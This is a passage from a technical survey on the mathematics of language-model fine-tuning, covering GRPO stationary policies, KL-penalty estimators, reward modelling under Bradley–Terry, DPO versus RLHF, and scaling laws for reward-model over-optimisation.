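GRPO's objective changes after every update because the advantages depend on the policy that generated the group of responses. Vojnovic and Yun therefore look for a stationary policy, which the next update would leave unchanged. They ignore clipping, which has no effect when steps are small, and treat each response as a single choice rather than a series of tokens.

Let a(y) be the average advantage of response y when the rest of its group comes from the current policy. With π_old held fixed, the objective is

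Σ_y π(y) a(y) − β Σ_y π_old(y) [π_ref(y)/π(y) − log(π_ref(y)/π(y)) − 1].

Raising π(y) slightly increases the first sum at the rate a(y). Once π and π_old are equal, it increases the penalty at the rate β(1 − π_ref(y)/π(y)). At a stationary policy, the difference between these two rates must be the same for every response the policy uses, or moving probability from one response to another would help. Averaged over the policy, both rates are zero: advantages sum to zero in every group, and both distributions sum to one. The common difference must therefore also be zero, which gives

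π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β).

The multiplier here is 1/(1 − a(y)/β) rather than the tilted distribution's exponential. It is close to an exponential when a(y)/β is small but goes to infinity as a(y) approaches β. The resulting target has the same form as the optimum under a KL(π_ref, π) penalty in the first section, with the advantage in place of the reward. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's penalty, which its designers meant to estimate KL(π, π_ref), has the gradient of KL(π_ref, π) at a stationary policy.

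Their simplest case has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and groups of two. If the two responses differ, their advantages are 1 and −1. If they agree, both are zero. When the policy is right with probability p, a correct response meets an incorrect one with probability 1 − p, so its average advantage is 1 − p. With s again the reference model's success rate, the stationary condition becomes

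β(p − s) = p(1 − p),

and its solution is

p = ½ [1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βs)].

In the running example with a verifier, A is wrong, B and C are right, and s = 0.5. At β = 0.455, the tilted distribution is 90% correct, but GRPO settles at 82%. B and C have equal advantages, so they keep their ratio of 3 to 2, and GRPO's full target is (0.18, 0.49, 0.33), compared with (0.10, 0.54, 0.36) for the tilted distribution.

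For very large groups, the advantage of a correct response is √((1 − p)/p), and the condition becomes β(p − s) = √(p(1 − p)). The table compares the targets at β = 0.455.

| Success rate before training | Tilted distribution | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 55% | 83% |
| 10% | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 96% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% | 99.8% |

The biggest difference is on hard prompts. Vojnovic and Yun prove that if the reference model has any chance of answering correctly, however small, the target's share of correct answers is at least 1 − β for groups of two and at least 1/(1 + β²) for very large groups. At β = 0.04, which they cite as the default in Hugging Face's training library TRL, these minimums are 96% and 99.8%. They conclude that at practical settings the target may depend mostly on the reward and hardly at all on the reference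 model.

A training run can still stop far from a stationary policy. At a 1% success rate, only about 2% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, and all the other pairs have zero advantages.

### A penalty that weakens as rewards become uniform

With very large groups, a(y) is the response's reward minus the policy's average reward, divided by the standard deviation σ of rewards under the policy. Dividing a(y) by β therefore divides the centred reward by βσ, which Vojnovic and Yun call the effective weight of the penalty. For rewards of 0 and 1, σ = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the policy's answers that are correct. This gives σ = 0.5 when half the answers are correct, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. At β = 0.455, the effective weight falls from 0.23 to 0.14 to 0.045 across these three cases.

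The reference model therefore constrains the policy less as the policy concentrates. With a verifier, the policy only has to concentrate on one reward level, even if it spreads over several responses. A policy split evenly between B and C has σ = 0 because both are correct. The standard deviation is also small when nearly every answer is wrong, which partly explains why the 1% row of the table rises so far.

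Using the gradient of KL(π, π_ref) for the penalty would restore the exponential form, making the stationary policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(a(y)/β), though the advantages would still depend on the policy. But for groups of two and a 0/1 reward, the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is (1 − p) + p = 1, whatever the value of p. The target is then the tilted distribution, under which 90% of answers are correct.

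With very large groups and the corrected penalty, the gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect responses is 1/σ. This gap grows as accuracy rises, and a wider gap raises accuracy further. For a reference success rate of 0.5, reward and penalty can balance below 100% accuracy only if β is above about 1.5. Finite groups limit this feedback, because no response in a group of G can have an advantage above √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for a group of four.

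### When GRPO does optimise J

Dymetman writes that GRPO optimises "precisely" the KL-penalised objective. Vojnovic and Yun's last section shows that this would be nearly true if the algorithm subtracted the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, its penalty had the gradient of KL(π, π_ref), and clipping were negligible.

Even then, a factor of 1 − 1/G still multiplies the reward, because the mean that GRPO subtracts from each response's reward includes that reward. For a group of four, this has the same effect as raising β by a third, so in the example with β = 0.455, the target is 84% correct instead of 90%. Averaging over only the other responses in the group removes the factor.

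So "precisely" is too strong for GRPO as published. This doesn't affect Dymetman's results on mode collapse, because he analysed and maximised J itself. GRPO also keeps the ratios between equally rewarded responses, as J does, but his formula for choosing β to reach a given accuracy doesn't carry over to GRPO.

### Estimating the KL penalty

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so algorithms estimate the KL divergence from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied two common estimators, K1 and K3, in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). With ρ = π_ref/π for a sampled response, K1 is −log ρ and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT used K1 and DeepSeekMath used K3.

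K1 and K3 both give the right KL divergence on average. For the policy (0.10, 0.54, 0.36) and the usual reference, K1 is −1.61 for A and 0.59 for B and C, while K3 is 2.39 for A and 0.14 for B and C. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.37. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1.

An estimator of the KL divergence can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response comes up, and the full gradient is the sum of these two effects. Differentiating the estimator as part of the loss captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward captures only the second. Tang and Munos (2025) had already pointed out the error of differentiating the estimate in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and found it in several open-source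 projects and papers.

Shah and colleagues derived the average gradient for each combination. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems, sampling responses from the current policy.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | That of KL(π, π_ref), as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero, so no penalty | Often unstable |
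| K3 in the reward | That of KL(π, π_ref) minus token-level KL(π_ref, π) | Partial or complete collapse at every β tried |
| K3 in the loss, as in GRPO | That of token-level KL(π_ref, π) | Stable |

The values for A suggest why K3 in the reward is so harmful. The policy has already cut A's probability from 0.5 to 0.10, and a penalty should raise it again. K1 in the reward does so, because subtracting −1.61 increases A's reward. K3 subtracts 2.39 from A's reward and only 0.14 from B's and C's, so it lowers A's probability further. K1 in the loss isn't biased towards collapse, but it adds noise without restraining the policy, which Shah and colleagues suggest may be why it is unstable.

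Of the two stable choices, K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. The gains for Llama were 16% and 4%, respectively. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient, and in a further test on Qwen, this also did better than K3 in the loss alone.

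The correct gradient may not itself explain the gains, because the same β can restrain the policy by different amounts in the two configurations. These runs didn't divide by the standard deviation, so if whole responses are treated as single choices, the earlier algebra gives their targets. For a reference success rate of 0.5 and β = 0.05, the target is virtually 100% correct with K1 in the reward and 97.6% with K3 in the loss. Lower β also gave better results with both methods, so K1 may have benefited partly from a weaker penalty. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and divergence from the reference, but say that neither explains the difference.

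Multiplying each K3 estimate by π/π_old before differentiating corrects its bias in the loss, as Vojnovic and Yun describe. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports using this kind of correction, and explains that the original estimator behaves worst on tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference. Its gradient on such a token is weighted in proportion to ρ, so a token at one five-hundredth of its reference probability gets a weight of 500. Another option is K2, half the square of log ρ, which *KDRL* (2025) shows is a biased estimate of the divergence but has an unbiased gradient in the loss.

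### Training without a KL term

*AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) both follow DAPO, a GRPO variant, and omit the penalty so that the models explore more.

With β at zero, the stationary condition requires only that every response the policy can produce has an average advantage of zero. With a verifier, this means the responses are either all correct or all wrong. An always-wrong policy meets the condition only because its groups provide no training signal, and even a small chance of a correct answer moves training away from it. Every fully correct policy meets the condition, so the split between B and C again depends on the course of training. Clipping doesn't set a target either, because it limits the distance from the previous policy, not from the reference.

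Dividing by the standard deviation still matters when one network is trained on many prompts. With large groups, it multiplies each prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate on that prompt. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. GRPO without a KL term therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of on average accuracy. A network that could answer every prompt correctly would maximise both objectives, but if the network can't do that, the two can favour different prompts.

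Experiments support keeping the KL penalty mostly because it stabilises training. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on code reasoning with fresh samples, the run without the penalty did best. In asynchronous training, where responses come from an older copy of the policy, runs without the penalty became unstable, and using either the K1 estimator in the reward or the K3 estimator in the loss stabilised them.

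### Separating above-average from below-average responses

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's comparison with the mean reward but uses it to define two distributions. The first covers responses whose reward r is above the mean and weights each by (r − mean) exp(r). The second covers responses below the mean and weights each by (mean − r) exp(−r). The paper's algorithm, f-GRPO, trains the policy to distinguish the two distributions using an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes KL.

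With the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reference model's mean reward is 0.7. The above-average distribution gives B 8% and C 92%, and the below-average one contains only A. For the standard choices in the paper, with unlimited groups and a perfect fit, the next policy drops every below-average response and keeps the others in their reference proportions, which gives (0, 0.6, 0.4). The mean reward is now 1.4, so B is below average and the following round leaves only C. With a verifier's 0/1 rewards, the first round reaches the filtered model and later rounds change nothing. The limit doesn't depend on β in either case. When one response has the highest reward, f-GRPO therefore ends at that response alone, as unpenalised reward maximisation does.

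The measured gains over GRPO are small. Haldar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on difficult problems using six different divergences. All six were about one percentage point more accurate than GRPO on GSM8K and MATH500, two standard mathematics tests, but several did worse than GRPO on smaller competition sets.

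## Reward modelling and DPO under the Bradley–Terry assumption

Most prompts have no verifier. Nobody can write a program that reliably returns 1 for a tactful email and 0 for a clumsy one, so developers show people two responses, ask which is better, and infer a reward from their choices. This assumes that a true reward exists and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Fitting a reward model

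Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. For each comparison, the loss is

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)),

where y_w is the response that the annotator chose, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function.

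For a single pair, the best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds of the annotators' preference. If 73 of 100 annotators choose C over B, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27) ≈ 0.99, close to the true gap of 1. A real network fits all pairs and prompts with the same parameters, so it can also score responses that nobody compared.

The data determine the score gap between two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If comparisons of A with B put B 1 point higher, and comparisons of B with C put C 1 point higher, then C scores 2 points above A. The model then predicts that 88% of people would choose C over A, even if nobody compared the two directly. If annotators only compare A with B, the data contain nothing about C, and its score depends on how the network generalises.

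### What comparisons can identify

Comparisons can't reveal a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, so even with unlimited data, the overall level of a reward model's rewards for each prompt is arbitrary.

Different reward functions can produce the same data. This ambiguity is harmless if those reward functions also lead to the same result in the intended application (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

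The constant doesn't affect the tilted distribution, but it does affect some other uses of the same reward model. A developer who discards every response with a score below zero, or who looks for the prompts with the lowest average score, is relying on the absolute level of the reward, which the comparisons don't determine.

Skalse and colleagues also consider noiseless comparisons, which reveal only which option is better. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 then give the same data as rewards of 0, 1 and 4. This data is enough to identify the best response but not the tilted distribution, which depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. The Bradley–Terry model can recover those sizes only because people sometimes choose the worse response.

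### Deriving DPO from the tilted distribution

Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model and then trains the policy on it. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It starts from the tilted formula solved for the reward, as in the first section:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The first term on the right is the implied reward of y, meaning the reward for which π would be the optimal policy, up to a constant. The second term is hard to calculate because Z is a sum over all possible responses. But Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards. Substituting this difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

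−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

The policy is now the only unknown. Minimizing this loss is ordinary supervised learning and requires no reward model or sampling of responses during training.

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so all implied rewards are zero and each response in a pair has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. At the target, the implied rewards equal the true rewards minus a constant, so they predict people's choices correctly. With enough data on all the pairs, no other policy fits the choices as well, so DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same target.

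### What the derivation takes for granted

The policy network has to be able to represent the target distribution. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) gives exact conditions for this in a simple case, where rewards are linear in one set of features and the policy's log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, linear in another. The reference model must belong to the policy class, and the policy's features must be able to express everything that the reward's features can.

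DPO also needs comparisons that cover the responses the policy might produce. If annotators only compare A with B, the loss at β = 1 is lowest when B is 1.63 times as likely as A. Policies that give A, B and C probabilities of (0.19, 0.31, 0.50) and (0.0038, 0.0062, 0.99) therefore have the same loss, although the second almost always answers C. Two-stage RLHF has no more information about C's reward, but it samples from the policy during training and penalises making C more likely than it is under the reference model. DPO's loss uses the reference model's probabilities only for responses in the data.

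Finally, the labels have to be noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Suppose ten annotators compare A with B and all choose B. The loss per comparison is 0.31 at an implied reward gap of 1, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. It always falls as the gap widens, so it has no minimum. At β = 0.1, a gap of 5 already makes B about 3 × 10²¹ times as likely as A. For any β, the loss approaches zero only as the ratio of A's probability to B's goes to zero, so β no longer restrains the policy on this pair. If one annotator had chosen A, the loss would be lowest at a gap of log 9 ≈ 2.2.

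Many preference datasets have one label per pair, which makes every pair unanimous. Sharing parameters across prompts averages the labels to some extent, but a large network can fit many of them individually. A reward model has the same problem, since its loss is the same function of the reward gap between the two responses. But its developers can limit its output or stop its training early, so the KL penalty in the second stage acts on a finite reward. Nika and colleagues, for example, restrict rewards to between 0 and 1.

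The policy can widen the gap between the preferred response B and the rejected response A while making both less likely, as long as A's probability falls faster. The lost probability can go to a third response, C. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implied rewards drifted towards infinity and even preferred responses often ended up with almost no probability.

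### When one of the networks is too limited

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It evaluates each final policy by J, the penalised objective, calculated with the true reward.

| | Policy network can represent the target | Policy network cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Both reach the optimum | RLHF is at least as good |
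| Reward model cannot | DPO is at least as good | Either can be better |

As an example of the lower-left case, suppose the reward model has to give B and C the same score, and annotators compare every pair equally often. The best fit puts both responses 1.42 above A, so at β = 1 two-stage RLHF reaches (0.19, 0.48, 0.32), with a J of 0.93. DPO doesn't use that reward model, so it still reaches (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), with a J of 1.03.

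In the upper-right case, RLHF has an advantage almost by definition, because it learns the true reward exactly and then maximises J over the policies that the network can represent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO instead finds the implied reward whose predicted choices are closest to people's actual choices, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. DPO measures closeness by a forward KL between the outcomes of comparisons, whereas RLHF minimises the reverse KL between the policy and the tilted distribution. Both are zero at the target, but they lead to different compromises when the network cannot represent it.

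Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2 after adding the same constant to each, which leaves their differences unchanged. We can therefore reuse the labels A, B and C, but here the reference model makes all three equally likely. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to 1, exp(θ) and exp(−θ), so it can make C more likely than A only by making B less likely than A. The table gives the results at β = 1, with unlimited data for DPO.

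| Method | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-stage RLHF | (0.25, 0.09, 0.66) | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | (0.31, 0.21, 0.48) | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs B and C | (0.31, 0.19, 0.51) | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and C | (0.12, 0.02, 0.87) | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and B | (0.24, 0.67, 0.09) | 0.85 | 0.58 |

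In the last row, most comparisons are between A and B, so DPO mainly fits the reward gap between those two. It can only do this by raising θ, which makes C less likely, and the policy ends up worse than the untrained one even though every label came from the true Bradley–Terry model. Two-stage RLHF isn't sensitive to the proportions of each pair, because a flexible reward model recovers all three gaps as long as each pair appears often enough.

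The reversal depends on a lopsided dataset. Sampling both responses from this reference model would make all pairs equally common, and DPO's J would then be only 0.04 lower than RLHF's. Shi and colleagues prove that this kind of gap can also persist in online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a correction that adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the data, so that the policy alone no longer has to fit every gap. A constraint prevents these numbers from accounting for any part of the reward that should change the policy. In the example, it requires B and C to have the same number. Setting that number to 1.5 and θ to −0.5 fits all three gaps exactly, so the proportions of the pairs no longer affect the result.

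AuxDPO's result is close to RLHF's only when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference model. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 and RLHF gives −0.053. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives −0.50 and RLHF gives about −1.00.

When Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, accuracy on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gains are large, but it was compared only with DPO and two DPO variants, so the results don't test the theory's prediction that AuxDPO comes close to two-stage RLHF.

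### Which network is more likely to fall short?

Reward models are often much smaller than the policies trained with them. Shi and colleagues mention a project with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. They argue that a policy also has a harder function to learn, so its larger size does not necessarily favour DPO.

A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose the first token according to how well the possible continuations will turn out. Suppose B and C start with the same token and A starts with a different one. At β = 1, the correct adjustment for the shared token is the log of the average of exp(reward) over B and C, weighted by their reference probabilities. This is 1.52 when the reference probabilities of B and C are in the ratio 3 to 2. Reversing that ratio raises the adjustment to 1.71, even though the rewards are unchanged.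 DPO therefore has to learn adjustments that depend on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities.

To test the four cases, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on a safety dataset, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the weak policy, and online DPO did better with the weak reward model. With both weakened, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to a particularly poor reward model. These experiments confirm the direction of the effects, but we can't tell from them which case a modern large model is in.

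### Error bounds with limited data

Nika and colleagues bound how far the average reward under RLHF and DPO can fall below the best possible. Let n be the number of comparisons, d_R the number of reward features and d_P the number of policy features. If the reward and policy classes both contain the correct solution, the estimation error is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. With 100 features of each kind and 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, the error is 0.1 for RLHF, while for DPO it is 0.01 at β = 1, 0.1 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.01. Both bounds also include a term proportional to β for the reward lost by staying near the reference model, so increasing β does not always tighten the DPO bound.

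If the true reward isn't linear in the features, RLHF has an additional error that more data can't remove. DPO's additional error is of order β KL(π, p), where p is the tilted distribution and π is the best policy in the class. By the identity in the first section, β KL(π, p) equals β log Z − J(π), the amount of J lost because the class is too small. Nika and colleagues say that tuning β can control this term, but as β falls, it goes to zero only if the class contains policies that come close to the highest reward.

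Shi and colleagues find that RLHF has an advantage even when both classes contain the right answer and have the same number of features, d. They consider two-token responses and a reward that depends on only k of the features. Reward modelling can use this sparsity to achieve a squared error of order (k log d)/n. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because mixing in the reference model makes nearly every feature matter. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the first rate is about a third of the second, again ignoring constants.

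The fast rate for reward models requires a search over subsets of features that is generally impractical. A practical estimator has a guarantee of √(k log d/n), which is weaker than the d/n lower bound for DPO throughout the range where that bound applies, when n is at least of order d². The proof therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the practical estimator. However, in Shi and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implied reward as data became scarce.

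### Does DPO need a reference model that already agrees with people?

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the optimal RLHF policy assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one in every pair.

Let δ be the log of the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's. Under the tilted distribution, the optimal δ is the reference model's δ plus the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the reference δ is −3, the gap is 1 and β is 0.5. Then δ at RLHF's optimum is −3 + 1/0.5 = −1, so the rejected response is still e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. This violates the condition, so DPO should have a different optimum.

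With a gap of 1, 73% of labels favour the better response. DPO's average loss is lowest when the implied gap, 0.5(δ + 3), is also 1, which again gives δ = −1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of δ, and one of their formulas gives DPO the same optimum as RLHF.

Their proof that the condition is necessary raises δ above RLHF's optimum and shows that DPO's loss falls, but it counts only the labels that favour the better response. Moving δ from −1 to 0 lowers the loss on those labels from 0.31 to 0.20, but raises the average loss over all labels, including the 27% that favour the worse response, from 0.582 to 0.605. The same argument would work equally well with a reference model that met the condition, so it would prove that DPO and RLHF are never equivalent. It describes the case of unanimous labels, where DPO's implied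 gap grows without limit.

Equivalence to RLHF does not guarantee good behaviour. In the example, the target that both methods share gives the worse response a higher probability, because the reference model makes it 20 times as likely as the better one and the penalty is too strong for the reward to reverse that. A β below 1/3 would make the better response more likely.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference δ has a standard deviation of 47, while the reward gap divided by β averages only 0.20, so the sign of the optimal δ depends almost entirely on the reference model. Each extra token lowers the probability of a response, so a good answer that is 100 tokens longer than a bad one could easily be e⁵⁰ times less likely. The 45.5% figure is therefore hard to read as a measure of how often the model disagrees with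 people.

### Weak gradients and a constrained alternative

A separate argument in the same paper is about training speed. The size of DPO's update on a pair is proportional to σ(−β(δ − δ_ref)), where δ_ref is the reference model's δ. This weight starts at 0.5 for every pair and shrinks as the policy improves on the reference. For a pair with δ_ref = −47 and β = 0.1, the weight is about 0.009 when the two responses become equally likely. The loss on that pair is then small, so a limited training run may leave many such pairs with the rejected response still more likely, even though the two methods have the same optimum.

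Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a reward for high δ to the RLHF objective. In the resulting loss, the implied gap has to exceed a margin of

γ(1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)),

where γ sets the strength. With γ = 0, CPO is the same as DPO. Otherwise, it raises the optimal δ by the margin divided by β, so in the example any margin above 0.5 puts the better response ahead. CPO thus deliberately replaces the tilted distribution with another target. The formula can't apply literally to long responses, whose probabilities are so small that the margin would be astronomical at the γ of 0.25 used in the experiments, so the implementation presumably rescales them.

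With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, DPO won 28.9%, and SimPO, a variant that doesn't use a reference model, won 30.0%. The 90% confidence intervals for CPO and SimPO overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length, CPO scored 26.6%, DPO 25.1% and SimPO 25.9%.

The gap was much larger when Yang and colleagues first degraded the reference model by training it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. CPO then scored between 24% and 28% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO between 15% and 17%, although the judge was different from the one in the earlier test. CPO is evidently more robust to a bad reference model. But degrading the reference model also worsens the target that DPO shares with RLHF, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from weak gradients.

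## Reward models that are only approximately right

A reward model fitted to a finite number of comparisons is always somewhat wrong, even if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Write e(y) for its error on response y, so that it gives y a score of r(y) + e(y). Training on these scores replaces the correct target p with

p̂(y) = p(y) exp(e(y)/β) / Σ p(y′) exp(e(y′)/β).

In words, the error multiplies each response's probability by exp(e(y)/β), and the sum rescales the result.

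If no error exceeds ε in either direction, every factor is between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β). The sum is an average of such factors, so it is in the same range, and the log-probability of any response changes by at most 2ε/β. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves the same bound for tilting a reference model by a bounded reward. Here the error replaces the reward, and the correct target replaces the reference model.

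In the running example at β = 1, overrating A by 2 changes the target from (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) to (0.62, 0.14, 0.25). The average true reward is then 0.63, below the untrained model's 0.70. At β = 0.5, the same error raises A's probability from 0.04 to 0.68.

The loss in J, measured with the true reward, is at most 2ε at any β, because p̂ has the highest penalised score under the reward model and replacing one reward with the other changes any policy's average reward by at most ε. In the example, J falls from 1.03 to 0.56. A developer who knew that the error was small everywhere could therefore optimise hard without much risk.

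### Small on average, large somewhere

Comparisons limit the reward model's average error, but not its error on every response. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard result for Bradley–Terry models. With n comparisons of responses from the reference model, the average squared error in the estimated difference in reward between two responses shrinks at a rate of 1/n. That average gives little weight to responses that the reference model rarely produces, so the error on them can be large.

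Response D from the first section has a reference probability of one in a million. If its true reward is 0 but the reward model gives it 20, the average squared error under the reference model is only 0.0004. Even so, at β = 1 the trained model's target gives D 99.4% of the probability, and the target's average true reward is almost zero.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues show how far accuracy under the reference model carries over to another policy. Up to constants, the average size of the error under π is at most

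√(C(π) × average squared error under π_ref), where C(π) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y).

The coverage coefficient C(π) is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. In the running example, it is 1.75 for the correct target and 5 for the policy that always answers C. For the policy that nearly always answers D, it is almost a million, and the formula's upper bound on the average error is 19.9, which matches that policy's actual average error.

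Coverage can also come from shared features, which can let a reward model generalise to responses that nobody compared. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study rewards that are linear in a set of features. They assume that the part of any feature vector outside the directions covered by the training data shrinks as the number of prompts n grows. The loss in J then falls roughly like 1/√n. They need this assumption even though they treat the rewards on the training prompts as exact.

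### Over-optimisation curves

If a policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, its score keeps rising while its true quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the change in gold score fitted

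R = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π, π_ref),

and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve rises, peaks and falls. By the time it is back at its starting level, the KL divergence is e² ≈ 7.4 times what it was at the peak.

In their runs, a KL penalty could limit how far the policy moved, but at a given KL divergence it raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. The curve also appears in methods that don't train a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

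The amount of preference data should determine how much optimisation a proxy can withstand. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in average true reward is at most

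σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}),

where q is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. If q = 1, the limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises it by 37%. The formula also suggests a KL budget of about log(qM), since a larger one can't raise the limit.

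Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, then either picked the response the proxy scored highest among N or reweighted the responses by the tilted formula. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-N selection, the peak gold score was almost linear in √(log M) (R² = 0.992). But log M fitted nearly as well (0.990), while √M fitted much worse (0.803). With the larger proxies, √(log M) was more clearly the best fit.

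This is good evidence that returns to data diminish quickly in this setting, but weaker evidence for the explanation. In the simple model, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, so the proxies shouldn't improve on new responses. They did improve, so they must have generalised. Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset had two prompts and their largest had 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. They didn't train a policy or collect human labels.

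### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors don't always make the curve turn down. Suppose that, across the reference model's responses, the true reward V and the error X are independent. The factor exp((V + X)/β) splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so under the target V has the same distribution as it would without error, for the same β. If V and X are both normal with standard deviation 1, the average true reward keeps rising with the KL divergence K, but by √K rather than the √(2K) of a perfect reward model, because part of the divergence goes into raising X.

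This argument requires the target to exist, so the tails of the two distributions can't be too heavy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if exp(tx) P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0, which means that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the reward model's scores have such a distribution under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

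The construction moves a little probability to extreme scores. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for x above 1. A policy that raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% gains about 15 in average score, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead raises the chance of a score above a million to 0.001%, the gain is again about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above x is exp(−x), reaching either probability would require a divergence of about 10.

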